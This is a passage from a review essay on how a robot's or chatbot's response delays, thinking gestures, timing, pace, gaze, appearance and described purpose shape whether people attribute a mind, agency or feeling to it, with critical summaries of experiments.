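Slower answers can also make a better impression. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 American adults work with a text chatbot. Some used it to create things, such as a slogan, and others to give advice, for instance to a friend thinking of becoming an artist. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed rate.

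All the answers came from the same model, but people rated them as less thoughtful when they arrived after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). People also rated answers as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay had no reliable effect on trust or on how many requests people made. People made more requests in creative tasks than in advice tasks (an average of 6.2 versus 5.1), but the type of task did not reliably change how delay affected their ratings.

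Thoughtfulness ratings rose by only about a third of a point. The question was also about whether the answers took the nuances of the task into account, so a high rating doesn't mean that people thought the chatbot had a mind.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why delay helped in one and hurt in the other. One likely reason is that people don't expect a chatbot to keep to the rhythm of speech, and can reread the task while they wait. The tasks may also matter, since a receptionist shouldn't need 6.5 seconds to find a booking, but someone asking for career advice might want the adviser to think first.

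Neither experiment used a physical robot. Maslych and colleagues cite some experiments that did, and these mostly agree with their results. People were more tolerant of a robot receptionist when it answered quickly, and delays made people more frustrated and angry while solving a task with a robot. The evidence that a delay makes an answer seem more thoughtful comes from studies that used text, and may not apply to a robot standing silently in front of someone.

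### Filling the silence

People usually look away, shift their weight or say "um" while they think, so the listener knows that an answer is coming. Maslych and colleagues similarly had some of their characters touch their chin or the back of their head and say something like "Hmm, let's see" while preparing an answer. Other characters had a rotating icon above their head and made a processing sound.

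The thinking behaviour made characters seem quicker to respond after delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, although the wait was just as long. But at a given delay, it did not reliably make them seem more competent or engaging than silence did. The icon and sound had no reliable effect on any measure. Asked which they would prefer in future, 35 of the 54 participants chose the thinking behaviour.

In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) tested gestures, speech and an icon separately. Eighteen people visited a virtual café and talked to Alex, a character who played their childhood friend. He took about two seconds to answer in every condition. His thinking gestures were tapping his fingers on the table or folding his arms and looking around.

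| What happened while Alex prepared an answer | Animacy (1–5) | Anthropomorphism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking gesture | 4.22 | 3.83 |
| Nothing | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Spoken filler, such as "hmm" | 3.44 | 3.39 |
| Loading icon above his head | 3.39 | 3.00 |

Gestures reliably raised perceived animacy compared with the spoken filler and the icon, but not compared with doing nothing, after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.22). Designers therefore have a reason to prefer a gesture to an icon, but the experiment doesn't establish that a gesture is better than having the robot stand quietly for two seconds.

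The result is also less surprising because the animacy questions included a rating from "stagnant" to "lively". A character who taps his fingers is livelier than one who doesn't, whether or not he seems to be thinking. Participants' comments more strongly suggest that they attributed a mind to Alex. One said it "felt polite to wait" when he looked as if he was thinking.

Spoken fillers may have performed poorly because the software picked them at random from 24 recordings, so a cheerful "hmm" could follow a serious question. Results from physical robots are mixed. Arora and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which phrases such as "Let me see" made the humanoid Robovie seem more alive than a silent delay did. Maslych and colleagues cite another experiment in which simple fillers made a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable.

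### Thought, reluctance or failure

When a robot is slow to respond, people have to guess why. Suppose someone asks a robot to carry a suitcase and it doesn't start for five seconds. If it looks the suitcase over, it may seem to be working out how to lift it. If it keeps looking at the person, it may seem reluctant, because people often hesitate before they refuse. Maslych and colleagues cite research in which people took a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative response. If the robot stands completely still, the person may conclude that its software has crashed.

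People take the intentional stance when they explain a robot's delay by thought or reluctance, and the design stance when they explain it by a crash. A longer delay can therefore make a robot seem more like an agent or less like one, depending on what else people see and what they expect of it.

Of the 140 participants in Tan and colleagues' study who noticed a delay, 31 per cent said that the AI was thinking or processing, while 14 per cent suspected a technical problem. Participants suspected a fault most often after the longest waits and in the advice tasks. One person who had waited 20 seconds wondered whether their internet connection had failed. People whom the researchers counted in the first group may not have meant that the AI was literally thinking, since one of them assumed only that a long answer took a while to generate.

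Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, asked people to explain such judgements in more detail. Twenty-four participants each interviewed four virtual women, asking each woman the same five questions. Either an experimenter controlled the woman's speech and movements live, or the system played back answers that the same experimenter had recorded earlier, which the researchers called computer control. In two of the four interviews, control switched after the second answer. Zhang and colleagues use "perceived agency" to mean the belief that a real person is in control, not the belief that the virtual woman can herself pursue goals and choose.

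Before each interview, the researchers truthfully told participants who would be in control at the start. Afterwards, participants rated how human-controlled the woman had seemed. Their ratings mostly matched who had been in control at the start, and the researchers found no evidence that people changed their minds after a switch. But participants liked the women more when a human controlled the later part of the interview. Live control, perhaps partly through its timing, seems to have affected how much they liked the women without changing their judgement of who was in charge.

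The participants then watched recordings of their interviews and explained what made the women seem human-controlled or computer-controlled. Thirteen took an empty or unexplained delay as a sign of a computer. Nineteen took visible thinking as a sign of a human, and 17 of them mentioned shifts of gaze. Two thought a short pause seemed human even without any sign of thinking, and three thought an immediate or fluent answer seemed like a computer's.

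One participant said that believing a human was in control may have led them to interpret delays as thinking. This illustrates how people with different beliefs can interpret the same silence differently. However, the reasons people gave in the interviews may not be what changed their judgement. By then, the researchers had told participants that control might have switched, so they were also looking for clues they might have ignored in conversation. Both kinds of control used a real person's speech and movement, so the interviews do not show how people would judge software that generated its own.

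Another participant paid attention to the pattern of delays across a whole interview. They said that real people don't always hesitate for the same length of time.

### A human range without a human distribution

No one can repeat an action with exactly the same timing. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes experiments in which Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues tested whether people notice when a robot does. In one experiment, the robot pointed at something on a screen, either after a fixed delay or when an experimenter in another room pressed a key. In another, it moved its eyes, either after a fixed delay or after delays based on recordings of a person's key presses. Participants had to decide whether a human or a program was in control.

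In the eye-movement experiment, published in 2015, nobody told participants how the two conditions differed. People with fewer autistic traits, according to a questionnaire, were better at telling the conditions apart, though they did not know what the difference was. The participants were healthy adults, so the result does not show how autistic people would do. It is also a correlation and doesn't show which of these traits matters or why.

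In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) varied the timing of the program's responses. They described their experiment as a non-verbal Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Participants in this experiment had only the timing of button presses to judge by.

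In a joint Simon task, two partners share a simple job. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* describes a version in which one partner responds to white squares and the other to white diamonds, whichever side of the screen they appear on. Ciardo and colleagues tested people in pairs, in separate rooms, with each person doing a joint Simon task with an iCub robot beside them. The robot's button presses came from the other participant in the pair in the teleoperated condition, and from a computer in the programmed condition.

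To write the program, the researchers had measured the speed and accuracy of people's responses and worked out an average profile. They then varied this profile slightly, according to *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, an account from the Italian Institute of Technology, where the team worked. The program's response times stayed within the human range but were distributed differently from people's.

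Two invented sets of response times, in milliseconds, show the difference:

| | Response times, from fastest to slowest |
|---|---|
| Humanlike shape | 310, 320, 330, 340, 350, 370, 410, 590 |
| Even spread | 310, 350, 390, 430, 470, 510, 550, 590 |

Response times in both sets range from 310 to 590 milliseconds. In the humanlike set, six of the eight responses take 370 milliseconds or less, and a single slow response extends the range to 590. People's response times usually follow this pattern because there is a limit to how fast anyone can respond, but lapses of attention can make a response much slower. In the other set, the responses are spread evenly across the range.

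A partner could rule out a human after one impossibly early press. They would have to track many presses to notice an even spread, because a person could have produced any single time in the second set.

Participants recognised when a human controlled iCub more often than chance would predict, but they were no better than chance at recognising when the program controlled it. The robot passed the test only in this sense, and the result doesn't mean that participants took the program for a human most of the time.

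People may still have been able to tell the two conditions apart to some extent. If they had answered "human" 60 per cent of the time when a human was in control and 50 per cent of the time when the program was, they would have been at chance with the program, but their answers would have differed between the conditions. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that participants were sensitive to humanness.

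It is also uncertain whether the program was hard to identify because its response times stayed within the human range. The experiment compared the program only with a real person and had no condition with fixed times or times outside that range. The 2015 experiment suggests that people can detect a fixed delay, but it used eye movements instead of button presses. Ciardo and colleagues write only that people "might" use the range of variability to judge humanness.

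Participants were judging who controlled the robot, not whether it had a mind. Someone who answered "human" when the program was in control did not necessarily think that iCub itself wanted or felt anything. The result also comes from only a short exchange of button presses. IIT limits the conclusion to "this specific task", and Wykowska says there that the next step would be to test more complex behaviour.

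*I Am Looking for Your Mind* varied a robot's movements as well as their timing. The robot, iCub, appeared to play solitaire on a laptop and occasionally turned towards videos on a second screen. Depending on the condition, it either replayed a person's varied eye and head movements from a recording or repeated a single pattern. This is closer to what people would see a robot do at work, but the study can't isolate the effect of variable timing because the movements changed too.

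### Moving at a human pace

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, hypothesise that people attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed. They introduce the idea with the example of plants, which turn towards the light so slowly that few people think of them as wanting it. In a time-lapse film, the same movement can look purposeful.

First, 240 people rated the speed of various animals, plants and a rock, and how much of a mind each appeared to have. The closer something was to human speed, the more mind people attributed to it. The pattern also held among animals alone, which ranged from slow sloths to fast houseflies, and brain weight did not explain it. But people already have opinions about animals, and these may have influenced both ratings.

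In the second study, 63 students watched nine short films of unfamiliar things: robots, moving shapes and action figures, including a plastic Godzilla. The robots ran, jumped, hammered in a nail or found their way across a room or rocky ground. Each student saw three films at roughly human speed, three in slow motion and three sped up, and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each figure seemed. Ratings were highest at human speed and lowest for the fast films.

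Changing the speed of a film also changes its length and how smooth the movement looks. The fast films lasted 3 seconds on average and the slow ones 88, so boredom or confusion could have lowered the ratings. Two further studies dealt with these problems. In one, 49 students watched people who really were walking slowly, normally or quickly along a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The students attributed the most mind to those walking at the normal speed, about 1.4 metres per second.

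In another experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob that oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The people in the background moved faster than the blob, slower or at the same speed, depending on the version. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when it moved at the same speed as the people. The blob moved identically in every version, so the length and smoothness of its movement can't explain the difference. The effect was small and only just reached statistical significance.

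Together, the four studies provide good evidence that pace affects how people rate minds. Their evidence about robots is weaker, because robots appeared only in the second study, where they were shown on film and analysed together with the shapes and action figures. The ratings also covered only thought and intention, not pain or pleasure.

Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, proposed that viewers may instead have a better impression of people who walk normally, and so rate them higher on anything desirable. In the original studies, which Preston had worked on, viewers rated only desirable qualities, such as intelligence. Scheming also takes a mind, so if normal walkers seemed to have more mind overall, they should have seemed more capable of scheming too.

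In a pilot study with the original films of walkers, 51 students rated people walking at normal speed higher on desirable mental traits (4.89 out of 7, compared with 4.22 for slow walkers and 4.68 for fast ones) and lower on undesirable traits (4.34, compared with 4.67 and 4.69). The undesirable traits formed a poor scale, because answers about deceptiveness, irritability and pain did not correlate well. A larger study, with 96 students and a better balance of traits, found the same pattern. How positively viewers felt about the walker statistically accounted for this pattern.

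Hernandez and colleagues also asked about feelings. In the pilot, normal walkers got the highest average rating for the capacity to feel pleasure, but slow walkers got the highest for pain (5.06, compared with 4.86 for normal walkers and 4.82 for fast ones). If a normal pace made people attribute more experience in general, it should have raised both ratings. These results concern human walkers, who everyone already knows can feel, so they don't establish why pace affected ratings of robots and blobs. But they suggest that a robot moving at a comfortable speed might get higher ratings for intelligence just because people like it more.

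### Slow motion and intent

Slowing down a film of a person can produce what looks like the opposite of the timescale bias. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016), participants watched surveillance footage of a real killing or replays of violent contact in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 people, those who watched in slow motion judged the action more intentional.

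Part of the reason was that the gunman seemed to have had longer to act. Viewers rated how much time he had to assess the situation before firing, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth's *CBR Briefing #64*. The researchers also simulated the verdicts of 1,000 juries. Jurors unanimously agreed that he had intended to kill in 39 juries when they saw the film at normal speed and in 150 when they saw it in slow motion.

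Viewers could correct for the playback speed. If an eight-second clip runs at a quarter of normal speed, the action took two seconds. *Time and video speed perception* notes that it remains unclear whether people do anything like this, even unconsciously. Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that the effect of slow motion remained even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. Showing people both the slow-motion and normal-speed versions reduced the effect but did not remove it, Caruso told WTTW in *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*.

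Research on referees has given mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that slow motion made referees more likely to choose a heavier penalty, especially for high-impact tackles. Referees may have seen more intent in slow motion, but the study did not measure perceived intent directly.

Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, pointed out that the earlier experiment on sport had used a single tackle and non-expert viewers. They showed 80 elite English football officials 60 incidents at normal or quarter speed. The officials called the contact deliberate in 56 per cent of cases at normal speed and 54 per cent in slow motion, a difference that was not reliable. Slow motion lowered their ratings of intent for yellow-card offences and tended to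 raise them for the more serious red-card offences, so it may have helped them tell the two apart.

Expertise may explain why the officials showed no general bias, since judging such incidents is their job. All the clips also lasted six seconds, so the slow ones showed less of what happened before and after the contact. Slow motion can evidently increase perceived intent, but not for every viewer or every kind of action.

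These findings are compatible with the timescale bias, because the viewers were answering different questions. Those watching the killing knew that the gunman had a mind and had to judge whether he had thought before firing. Those watching a slow robot or blob had to judge whether it had much of a mind at all, and they may have taken its slowness as a sign of limited ability. They could also have assumed that the slow pace was the robot's own, whereas people watching a replay know that someone has slowed the film down. The courtroom research therefore does not show that making a robot move slowly will make its actions seem more deliberate.

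### Where a movement pauses

Pausing at one point in a movement may affect observers differently from slowing the whole movement. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, studied this with Geister, a board game in which players know which of their own pieces are good and which are evil, but not which of their opponent's are. Players protect their good pieces and try to trick their opponent into capturing an evil one.

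The researchers first recorded people moving pieces. When they asked eight men to move an evil piece as though they wanted the opponent to take it, most paused longer before lifting it than they did with a good piece. The researchers then programmed a small robot arm to move a piece one square forward, always along the same path. In the basic version, it moved slowly and made two-second stops. Each of six other versions either sped up one part of the movement or shortened one stop to 0.2 seconds.

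Ten people watched the arm in person and compared each version with the basic one. They thought the arm was more intelligent when it made the long stop before lifting the piece, and more animate when it withdrew quickly after putting the piece down. The men had used the long stop to invite a capture, so copying the timing of a human gesture may not convey its meaning, particularly when observers don't know what the gesture is for.

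The experiment is too small to establish either effect. Comparing six versions with the basic one on seven ratings gives 42 possible tests, of which about two would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance, and two did. When the same ten people watched the movements on video, neither the effect on intelligence nor the effect on animacy was reliable. Tashiro and colleagues conclude that people respond more strongly to timing when the robot is physically present, but the effects may also have disappeared because they were due to chance.

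## How the cues compare with each other, with appearance and with belief

Separate experiments can't show whether a robot's gaze does more than its movement to make it seem to have a mind. Even two gaze experiments can be hard to compare. Pepper's head turns helped people find sandwich ingredients about 400 milliseconds sooner, while the robot face EDDIE sped up letter identification by at most 15 milliseconds, but the tasks were too different to show which robot's gaze had the stronger effect.

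Gaze effects measured in milliseconds can't be compared directly with the effects of smooth movement, which researchers usually study with questionnaires. Researchers can remove the units by dividing the difference between two conditions by how much scores vary, but the result then depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose smooth movement raises a robot's average animacy rating by half a point. If different people rate each version and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the standardised effect is 0.5. If each person rates both versions and the differences between their two ratings have a standard deviation of half a point, a common formula gives 1.0 for the same increase.

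The size of an effect also depends on how much the experimenter changes the cue. More people disliked a virtual character that took 6.5 seconds to answer than one that took 4, so the delay an experimenter chooses affects how important response time appears.

### Varying two cues at once

A factorial experiment avoids some of these problems by testing every combination of two or more cues and measuring the same outcome each time. To compare a face with responsiveness, for example, researchers would need four versions of a robot: one with both cues, one with neither and one with each cue alone. They could then see how much each cue changes ratings, and whether it does so only when the other is present. In the tic-tac-toe experiment with Baxter, smooth movement made the robot seem more animate only when people could see its body, which suggests such an interaction.

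*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of an AI adviser that has no body, each combining a human or machine photo, a human or machine name, and a humanlike or machinelike writing style. The version that was humanlike in all three respects scored 0.65 higher for humanlikeness than the one with a human photo and name but machinelike writing, and 0.57 higher than the one that was machinelike throughout. A human photo and name therefore did not raise the ratings when the writing was machinelike.

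Even a factorial experiment can't establish which cue matters more in general, because the result depends on how much each cue was varied. A slightly friendlier style might have had a smaller effect than a much more humanlike photo.

### A humanlike face and a reliable gaze

Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, varied appearance and behaviour independently in a gaze-cueing task. They blended pictures of a man's face and a robot's head to make one face that was 80 per cent human and another 20 per cent human. Every participant saw both. For one group, the faces looked towards the place where a letter was about to appear on 80 per cent of trials. For the other group, they did so on only half the trials, so following their gaze was no help.

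Participants did 160 trials with each face. Before and after, they rated on an eight-point scale whether they thought the face had a mind. The researchers recruited 86 students but analysed data from 63, because the others did not reach the required 90 per cent accuracy.

Reliable gaze produced a cueing effect of 26.4 milliseconds, compared with 15.4 for random gaze (p = 0.024), but did not clearly change the mind ratings. By contrast, the humanlike face averaged 6.18 for having a mind before the task and the robotic face 3.14, but people followed the gaze of both about equally (p = 0.67).

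Abubshait and Wiese conclude that appearance matters more for attitudes and behaviour more for performance, but their results are better evidence that gaze following and mind ratings measure different things than that a face outweighs behaviour. The letter appeared half a second after the eyes moved, which is long enough for people to shift their attention on purpose. Those who saw the reliable faces gained by doing so, whether or not they thought the faces had minds. Abubshait and Wiese also warn that people probably rated how much each face *looked* like something with a mind, not whether they believed it had one.

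The gap in ratings narrowed over the session as the humanlike face's rating fell to 5.29 and the robotic face's rose to 3.63, whether or not their gaze was reliable. Abubshait and Wiese suggest that the abrupt eye movements fell short of what people expected from a humanlike face, while the robotic face surprised people by giving social signals at all. They doubt that asking the same question twice caused the change, because the two ratings moved in opposite directions. But both moved towards the middle of the scale, as they would if people gave less extreme answers the second time.

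### When the less humanlike robot wins

Appearance does not always dominate ratings. In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) showed 160 people one video each of a robot. The robots included Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas and doglike Spot. In the clips where nobody struck or pushed the robots, people rated Spot as more conscious than Atlas (p < 0.001). The researchers think that seeing Spot open a door impressed people more than Atlas's human shape did, and conclude that "function appears to trump form".

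This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Spot and Atlas did different things in their videos, and the researchers had no footage of both robots performing the same action. Spot's doglike body is also a form that people associate with a rich emotional life. How the robots ranked also depended on the cue and the question. In the videos where a person mistreated the robots, the difference in consciousness ratings disappeared, yet viewers thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than Spot.

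### How people expect a robot to explain itself

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, studied appearance less directly. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, introduced as an autonomous household helper. The least humanlike was Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has one arm and a gripper. The others were NAO and Nadine, an android that closely resembles a woman. Participants read about ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each.

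The researchers then sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they referred to mental capacities. Those that did made up 64 per cent of explanations for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for NAO and 74 per cent for Nadine. The trend was reliable but weak (a rank correlation of 0.18), and the researchers did not correct for the many tests they ran. Because there was only one robot at each level, some other difference between the three could also have produced the trend.

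The rate was high even for the least humanlike robot. Kopecka and Such contrast this with earlier work in which people explicitly attributed mental capacities to robots only above a certain level of human likeness. They suggest that people may spontaneously treat a machinelike robot as having a mind but hold back when asked directly.

However, their scoring was generous. They counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire, though someone could give the first explanation for an automatic grocery order and the second for a sprinkler on a timer. People were more likely to mention scanning or sensors for the Toyota robot than for the other two, which suggests that some were avoiding mental language. Appearance slightly changed how often people referred to what the robot knew, noticed or wanted. But only four explanations in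 the whole study mentioned a feeling, so hardly anyone expected even Nadine to say that it had acted out of emotion.

### What people are told a robot is for

A description of a robot can affect how much mind people attribute to it, although Nadine's face did not. *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (Wang and Krumhuber, 2018) reports four studies in which people read about a robot's purpose and rated its capacities for emotion and cognition from 0 to 100. Emotion corresponds to experience. Cognition, which meant self-control, rationality and analytical thought, is close to agency.

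In the first study, 151 people read about robots with abilities such as learning movements from a demonstrator. One group also read that the robots would do social work, such as keeping lonely people company. Another read that they would do commercial work, such as helping customers in a shop, and a third read nothing about the robots' purpose. In a later study, 172 people saw pictures of robots' heads, each with a sentence saying the robot would have high or low social value, or high or low economic value.

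| What people read about the robot | Emotion | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Social work | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Commercial work | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| No purpose given | 11.6 | 64.6 |
| High social value | 36.9 | 60.0 |
| Low social value | 26.9 | 60.1 |
| High economic value | 24.1 | 59.1 |
| Low economic value | 23.0 | 51.3 |

A social purpose raised ratings of emotion but not cognition, and low economic value lowered ratings of cognition but not emotion. The first result may have arisen because a robot that keeps people company must talk to them, which might suggest a richer mind. But the same result appeared when the description gave only the robot's expected value. Participants in the later study could compare several descriptions and might have guessed what the researchers wanted, though those in the first study read about only one kind of purpose.

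In the last study, 110 people imagined that a robot would receive an electromagnetic shock. They expected a robot with high social value to feel more pain and sadness than the others, and they were least willing to sacrifice it.

All the average emotion ratings were well below the middle of the 0-to-100 scale. The 12-point gap between social and commercial work is similar in size to the effect of Kaspar's face in Gray and Wegner's experiment, which is about 10 points when converted to the same scale. This does not show that a one-sentence description affects people as much as a face does. The questions and participants differed, and Wang and Krumhuber's robots did nothing, so people had little except the description to go on. The studies do show that a description can lead people to attribute somewhat more feeling to a robot, even when they have not seen it move, look at anyone or respond.

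### The same key press with a different history

In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues changed what people believed about a robot and then had them watch it act. The robot was Cozmo, a toy about 18 centimetres long that runs on tracks. In a temporal binding task, Cozmo pressed the space bar and a tone followed 0.5 to 1.5 seconds later. Participants then held down the same key for as long as they thought the gap between the press and the tone had lasted. Holding it for less time than the actual gap indicated binding.

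In the first experiment, 32 people did this after key presses by Cozmo, the experimenter and themselves, and after a low tone from the computer. Binding was stronger for Cozmo than for the computer's tone (p = 0.037) but weaker than for the experimenter (p = 0.013). The participants seemed to fall into two clusters, as though some had responded to Cozmo as they did to a person and others as they did to the computer. With so few people, the clusters could be due to chance.

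The researchers then tried to produce the two responses deliberately. In a five-minute game, 112 people slid a cube towards Cozmo and pulled it back before the robot could tap it. For half of them, Cozmo appeared to play by itself and acted cheerful or disappointed after each turn. The others could see the experimenter controlling it. The experimenter stayed in view while this second group did the timing task, but left the room while the first group did it.

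Binding for Cozmo was stronger in the group that had seen it play by itself (p = 0.011), although still weaker than for a human. In the other group, Cozmo's key press had no more effect than the computer's tone. When asked about Cozmo's mind, the first group gave an average rating of 4.32 on a scale from 1 to 9 and the second gave 2.31. Both groups gave the human experimenter about 8.3.

Pascolini and colleagues' claim that binding occurred only after a social game can't be quite right, because both groups played the game and the first experiment found some binding without one. Watching somebody operate Cozmo may have removed binding that would otherwise have occurred, so the social version of the game may not have created it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the visible operator from that of the emotional animations.

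Both groups saw Cozmo make the same key press, and the press caused the tone in both cases, so neither the press alone nor a simple impression of cause and effect can explain why the groups responded differently. People's preference for mental over mechanical explanations statistically accounted for the difference in binding. But people gave those explanations after the timing task, so the analysis does not prove that they took the intentional stance before the difference in binding arose.

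### What pooling studies can add

Meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate, which helps when samples are small but not when the studies test different things. If a humanlike voice raises ratings of one robot by half a standard deviation and a humanlike face lowers ratings of another by the same amount, the average effect is zero, even though both features changed ratings. Researchers therefore also report heterogeneity, the variation in results beyond what chance would produce. An average effect of "humanlike design" is hard to use without knowing which features and robots the studies covered.

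Ye and Robert pooled 34 studies and found no significant difference between physically present robots and other representations in anthropomorphism, social presence or engagement. This is some reassurance about the many experiments that used videos and pictures, but the results varied across studies, so a robot's presence might matter in some tasks and not in others. Wallkötter and colleagues (2020), cited by Kopecka and Such, found that a robot's behaviour and the way researchers introduced it affected mind perception in virtual settings but not in real ones.

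A systematic review by Thellman and colleagues (2022) comes closer to comparing cues. According to Pascolini and colleagues, it found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, and that socially interactive behaviour such as eye gaze or emotional expression can change this pattern.

Studies can also be pooled only if they measured the same thing. Koban and Banks combined six studies of a humanoid robot, with 967 people in all, and treated rating the robot's mental capacities as a separate judgement from saying that it has a mind. Averaging answers to both kinds of question would hide the difference between them.

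### Whether a cue is enough by itself

These comparisons reflect a dispute about how cues work. According to the automatic account, simple cues such as eyes or self-started movement trigger mind attribution whatever people know about the robot. The effect should persist when people are told that the robot is only a machine, and should appear in fast responses even among people who deny that it has a mind. According to the context-dependent account, a cue triggers mind attribution only if the robot's appearance, the situation or people's beliefs support it, so the same movement should have a clear effect in one setting and little or none in another.

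Several findings support the automatic account. Nearly everyone who watched Heider and Simmel's triangles described them as living beings without prompting, and faces cued attention slightly even when people thought the faces belonged to a mannequin. Fussell and colleagues also found in 2008 that people can describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind.

Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025) describes two experiments with computer-generated pictures of humanoids, each with and without eyes. Eyes increased both perceived agency and perceived experience, and the effect also appeared in an experiment that did not rely on people's conscious judgements. Jari Hietanen, who led the work, thinks eyes affect mind perception before people are aware of it. Every picture showed a humanoid, so a stronger test would add eyes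 to an object without a humanlike body, such as a toaster.

The evidence that context matters is broader. A rectangle placed where a dot turns can make the dot look less alive, and a bare industrial arm interfered with people's movements only when its joints lined up more like a person's. EDDIE's gaze had three times the effect when people believed that a human controlled its eyes. People also responded differently to Cozmo's key press even though the physical action was the same. The link between autistic traits and sensitivity to a robot's timing suggests that differences between observers matter too.

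The effects of such cues may also depend on culture. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,400 people in several countries used a chatbot with more or less humanlike design and more or less sociable conversation. Each change made the chatbot seem more humanlike on several measures, and the two together had the largest effect. But the effect on how "humanlike" people rated it varied by country and was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan. The changes had no significant effect on how conscious it seemed.

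Part of the disagreement comes from the word "automatic", which can mean that a response is fast and unintended or that nothing else can alter it. Someone who hears the word "bank" understands it at once, but whether they think of money or a river depends on the conversation. An impression of a mind could likewise come quickly and still depend on what surrounds the cue. The experiments on context are strong evidence that a cue's effect can vary, but not that people deliberate before responding.

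Simple cues can probably shift attention or make something look alive with little help from context, while impressions of what a robot knows and wants probably depend on context much more. Researchers could test this by having the same robot turn towards an object or away from it, and telling people that it can see, that an operator controls it or that it is replaying random movements. If the turn affected fast responses equally under all three descriptions but changed what people said about the robot's knowledge under only one, the explanations based on cues and on belief would both be partly right.

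Most experiments on movement, gaze and timing did not measure apparent feeling, so the dispute over it has hardly begun. In the table below, "good" means reasonably controlled experiments mostly show that the cue strengthens the impression. "Mixed" means results conflict or come from small or confounded studies, and "missing" means the effect has been tested directly little or not at all with robots or simple moving objects.

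| Cue | Animacy | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-started movement | Good | Mixed: seldom enough alone | Missing |
| Efficient route to a goal | Mixed | Good for goals, disputed for desires and beliefs | Missing |
| Responding to what others do | Missing | Good in infants, thinner in adults | Missing |
| Smooth path or speed profile | Mixed | Mixed: no reliable effect so far | Missing |
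| Gaze direction | Missing | Mixed: stronger in adults than in young children | Missing |
| Response delay and signs of thinking | Mixed | Mixed | Missing |
| Humanlike variation in timing | Missing | Mixed: people judged who was in control | Missing |
| Human pace | Missing | Mixed: few of the results concern robots | Missing |
| Humanlike appearance | Mixed | Mixed | Good, though ratings often stay low |
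| Stated purpose or other beliefs about the robot | Missing | Mixed | Good, mostly from written descriptions |

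## From apparent agency to apparent feeling and moral concern

People who think that a robot has noticed them and wants something may go on to treat it as something they shouldn't hurt. An argument from a robot's behaviour to its moral treatment has three steps:

1. A robot's movement, gaze and timing make it seem to be an agent.
2. Whatever seems to be an agent also seems to feel.
3. Whatever seems to feel receives moral concern.

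If all three steps held, giving a robot livelier eyes would also make people more reluctant to mistreat it, but the effect would weaken along the way because each step is only a tendency. Suppose a cue raises apparent agency by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of apparent agency raises apparent feeling by 0.3, and each standard deviation of apparent feeling raises moral concern by 0.3. If the cue affects moral concern only through these steps, it raises it by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 15,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

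The first step, from cue to apparent agency, holds for only some cues. Taking a sensible route to a goal can make a thing seem like an agent, but Beier and Carey found that responding promptly is not always enough.

The word "agent" may also mean different things in the first step and the second. An infant who expects a circle to take the shortest path need only think that the circle has a goal, but the agency that Gray and colleagues measured includes self-control, planning and morality. A cue could easily make something seem to have a goal without making it seem capable of these, and it isn't obvious that something with only a goal should seem able to suffer.

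### Seeing red without feeling pain

Arico, Fiala and colleagues make the best case for the second step with the AGENCY model, which they proposed in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*. According to the model, when something has simple features such as eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour, people are automatically disposed to attribute conscious states to it, including pain.

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, reported results that seem to contradict this. They told people about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, which followed an instruction to pick out a box of a particular colour and move it. People without training in philosophy tended to agree that Jimmy saw red but to deny that it felt pain in a similar story. Philosophers usually group seeing red and feeling pain together, because there is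 something it is like to do either.

Sytsma and Machery suggested that ordinary people sort mental states by valence, meaning whether a state feels pleasant or unpleasant. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing red is neither. Sytsma writes in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that he came to doubt this explanation, but he still defends the finding. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the study to other cultures and concluded that the philosophers' concept of consciousness is not widespread.

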